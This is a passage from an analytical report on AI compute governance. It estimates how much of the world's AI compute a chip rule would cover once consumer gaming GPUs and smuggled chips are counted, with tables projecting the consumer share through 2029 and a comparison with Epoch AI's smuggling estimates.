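| Fine-tuning a small model | 0.6 | 9.6 | 69.6% | 61.2% |
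| Inference with a small model | 2.1 | 11.1 | 66.5% | 47.0% |
| Consumer cards counted in full | 21 | 30 | 42.3% | |

The high case for frontier training assumes that one buyer has collected a million RTX 4090s and runs them at half their rated speed. For fine-tuning and inference, the high case assumes that everyone leaves their PC on day and night, so the cards are idle 94 percent of the time. Such constant uptime is physically possible but very unlikely, since most owners have no reason to pay for the electricity.

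One argument for using a u above the central value is that D includes the idle hours of data-center chips, so leaving out those of gaming cards is inconsistent. But an operator can put an idle data-center chip to work within minutes, while a gaming PC that is switched off needs its owner to turn it on. If AI chips were available only half of the time, u for inference would in effect double to 20 percent, and the governed share would be 62.5 percent.

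Since all these fractions are uncertain, a break-even value is more useful than a precise estimate. To lower the governed share by a tenth, from 71 to 64 percent, usable consumer compute has to equal a ninth of D, or 3.4 million H100e, which requires a u of 16 percent. The required u falls to 11 percent if the raw total is 32 million H100e and rises to 31 percent if it is 11 million. Inference with small models could plausibly reach these levels, but frontier training could not.

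The choice of D matters less. If D were all 39 million H100e sold by September rather than the 31 million running, the governed share with consumer cards counted in full would rise from 42 to 46 percent.

Governments could also extend a rule to the fastest consumer cards. The top 5 percent of cards supply 3.9 million H100e, and covering them would raise the governed share from 42 to 50 percent if all consumer cards count in full. Governments would then have to enforce the rule on about 15 million cards.

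### Why inference needs more than one value

The 10 percent figure for inference applies only to small models and short texts. A 30-billion-parameter model needs about 24 GB of memory even with 4-bit weights, which lowers u to about 2 percent and leaves the governed share at 70 percent.

Gaming cards do even worse at agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks on its own. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many such tasks a chip can serve at once. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the index assumes that each task has 262,000 tokens of text already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. For a typical model of around 30 billion parameters, this cache takes about 34 GB of memory, more than any current gaming card has. Only workstation cards with a lot of memory, or several gaming cards together, could do this work.

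The combined capacity of AI chips for agentic inference also grew 4.6-fold in one year, while their peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide about 73 percent of the agentic capacity but 50 percent of the peak speed. The index is theoretical, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 reached about half of its calculated output. That error is far too small to change the result for cards that can't hold the cache.

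A single governed share for inference is misleading because gaming cards add a noticeable amount of compute for chatting with a small model but almost none for running long tasks with a large one.

### The same calculation in 2023

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates from the start of 2022 to March 2023 add up to about 0.4 million H100e, or 4 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits. AI Impacts estimated 4 × 10^21 for all GPUs and TPUs in early 2023, ten times as much.

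Gaming cards explain only part of that gap, because the two totals also differ in number format and scope. AI Impacts used 32-bit speeds for GPUs, and its spending data appear to include integrated graphics. Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for other companies, so they leave out earlier AI chip sales, including about a year and a half of A100 sales.

Using the same number format for the AI chips and the total changes the ratio a great deal. Epoch AI's data include about 820,000 A100s and A800s and 100,000 H100s and H800s up to March 2023. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, these chips perform about 2.3 × 10^19 operations per second, or 0.6 percent of AI Impacts' total. But this figure excludes the chips' matrix units, so it greatly understates their performance.

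A comparison at 8 bits is fairer but requires a guess about which gaming cards people owned in early 2023. Suppose 300 million were in use. If half had no matrix units and did 20 trillion operations per second, and the rest averaged 110 trillion, together they had the computing power of about 10 million H100e, 25 times Epoch AI's figure for AI chips. A rule covering every chip in Epoch AI's count would then have governed 4 percent of the combined computing power of gaming cards and AI chips. If including older AI chips doubled Epoch AI's figure, the share would have been 7 percent.

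On this estimate, the raw speed of consumer cards doubled between early 2023 and September 2026, which is growth of about 24 percent a year. The table assumes that they grew steadily at that rate:

| Date | AI chips sold (million H100e) | Consumer cards in use (million H100e) | Consumer part of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | 0.4 | 10 | 96% |
| December 2023 | 1.6 | 12 | 88% |
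| December 2024 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 68% |
| December 2025 | 20 | 18 | 47% |
| June 2026 | 31 | 20 | 39% |

In 2023, leaving out gaming cards mattered more than any error in counting AI chips. By 2026, the two effects were closer in size. If the count of AI chips (D) were off by a factor of 1.5, the combined total would now change by up to 15 million H100e, while including or excluding every gaming card would change it by 20 million.

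### How fast the consumer part is shrinking

Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to quarterly sales and found that AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. If the compute of consumer cards keeps growing by 24 percent a year, its ratio to the compute of AI chips falls by a factor of about 2.7 (3.3 ÷ 1.24) each year, halving every eight or nine months.

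That rate is probably too fast for the next few years, because the trend includes a surge in 2023. Epoch AI now says that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold that year but have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since. It sees some signs of a further slowdown, though these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The table starts from 31 million H100e of AI chips and 21 million of consumer cards, and shows the consumer part of the total under each growth rate:

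| Growth of AI chips per year | September 2026 | September 2027 | September 2028 | September 2029 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 times (rate since 2024) | 40% | 25% | 14% | 8% |
| 2.7 times (low end of the range) | 40% | 24% | 12% | 6% |
| 3.3 times (trend since 2022) | 40% | 20% | 9% | 3% |
| 4.1 times (high end of the range) | 40% | 17% | 6% | 2% |

Growth in the consumer stock makes little difference to the consumer share. If the memory shortage stopped that growth completely, the share in September 2027 would be 21 percent instead of 25 percent at the slowest rate. A slump in AI spending would matter much more, because the decline in the share depends entirely on companies continuing to buy AI chips at this pace.

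Satariano and colleagues report that the world is on pace for about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. If that figure is in H100-equivalents, it is a little below what growth of 2.5 times a year would give. Consumer GPUs' share of compute would then be about 15 percent if every card is counted in full, and under 2 percent if a tenth of the cards' compute is usable.

Although consumer cards make up a shrinking share of the total, their combined raw speed rises, on the same assumptions, from 21 million H100e in 2026 to about 32 million in 2028. A government has less reason each year to count gaming cards if it wants to know what share of frontier training it can see, but if it wants to prevent a certain kind of fine-tuning, it faces more capable home hardware each year, whatever happens in data centers.

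### Comparison with smuggled chips

Smuggled AI chips are another source of compute outside the rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the time.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two methods. One starts from indictments and news investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100e were diverted or went missing. Two cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up about 90 percent of that. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or overstated claims, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, which gave a median of 530,000 H100e.

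The other method multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one handles, then adds chips that buyers import without a dealer. Its median estimate is 700,000. It is encouraging that the two methods agree, but they partly rely on the same cases. The detection rate is the weakest assumption. Epoch AI thinks it could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent, and the low end implies eight times as much smuggling as the high end. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, made a lower estimate of 452,000 H100e through 2025, partly because it assumed fewer Blackwell chips.

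The raw consumer total is 32 times the median estimate of smuggled compute. The usable part equals the smuggled compute when u is about 3 percent, the central value for fine-tuning. Usable consumer compute is about three times the smuggled compute for inference with small models and about a twentieth of it for frontier training.

Smuggled chips are also easier to use together than gaming cards, because they have fast links and a lot of memory, and a company that buys thousands of them can put them in one data center. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* puts the compute of Chinese companies at 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, apparently without smuggled chips. Adding the median estimate of smuggled compute would raise that total by more than half. Stopping smugglers is therefore a much better use of enforcement than tracking gaming cards if the goal is to limit frontier training.

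Unlike consumer cards, smuggled chips are already in D, because Epoch AI counts them when their makers sell them. They lower the governed share only if they had been wrongly counted as governed. At the end of 2025, a rule thought to cover 71 percent of 20 million H100e would have covered 67.7 percent if 660,000 of the H100e counted as governed had been smuggled. Counting consumer cards would have lowered the share by the same amount if about 5 percent of their raw compute had been usable.
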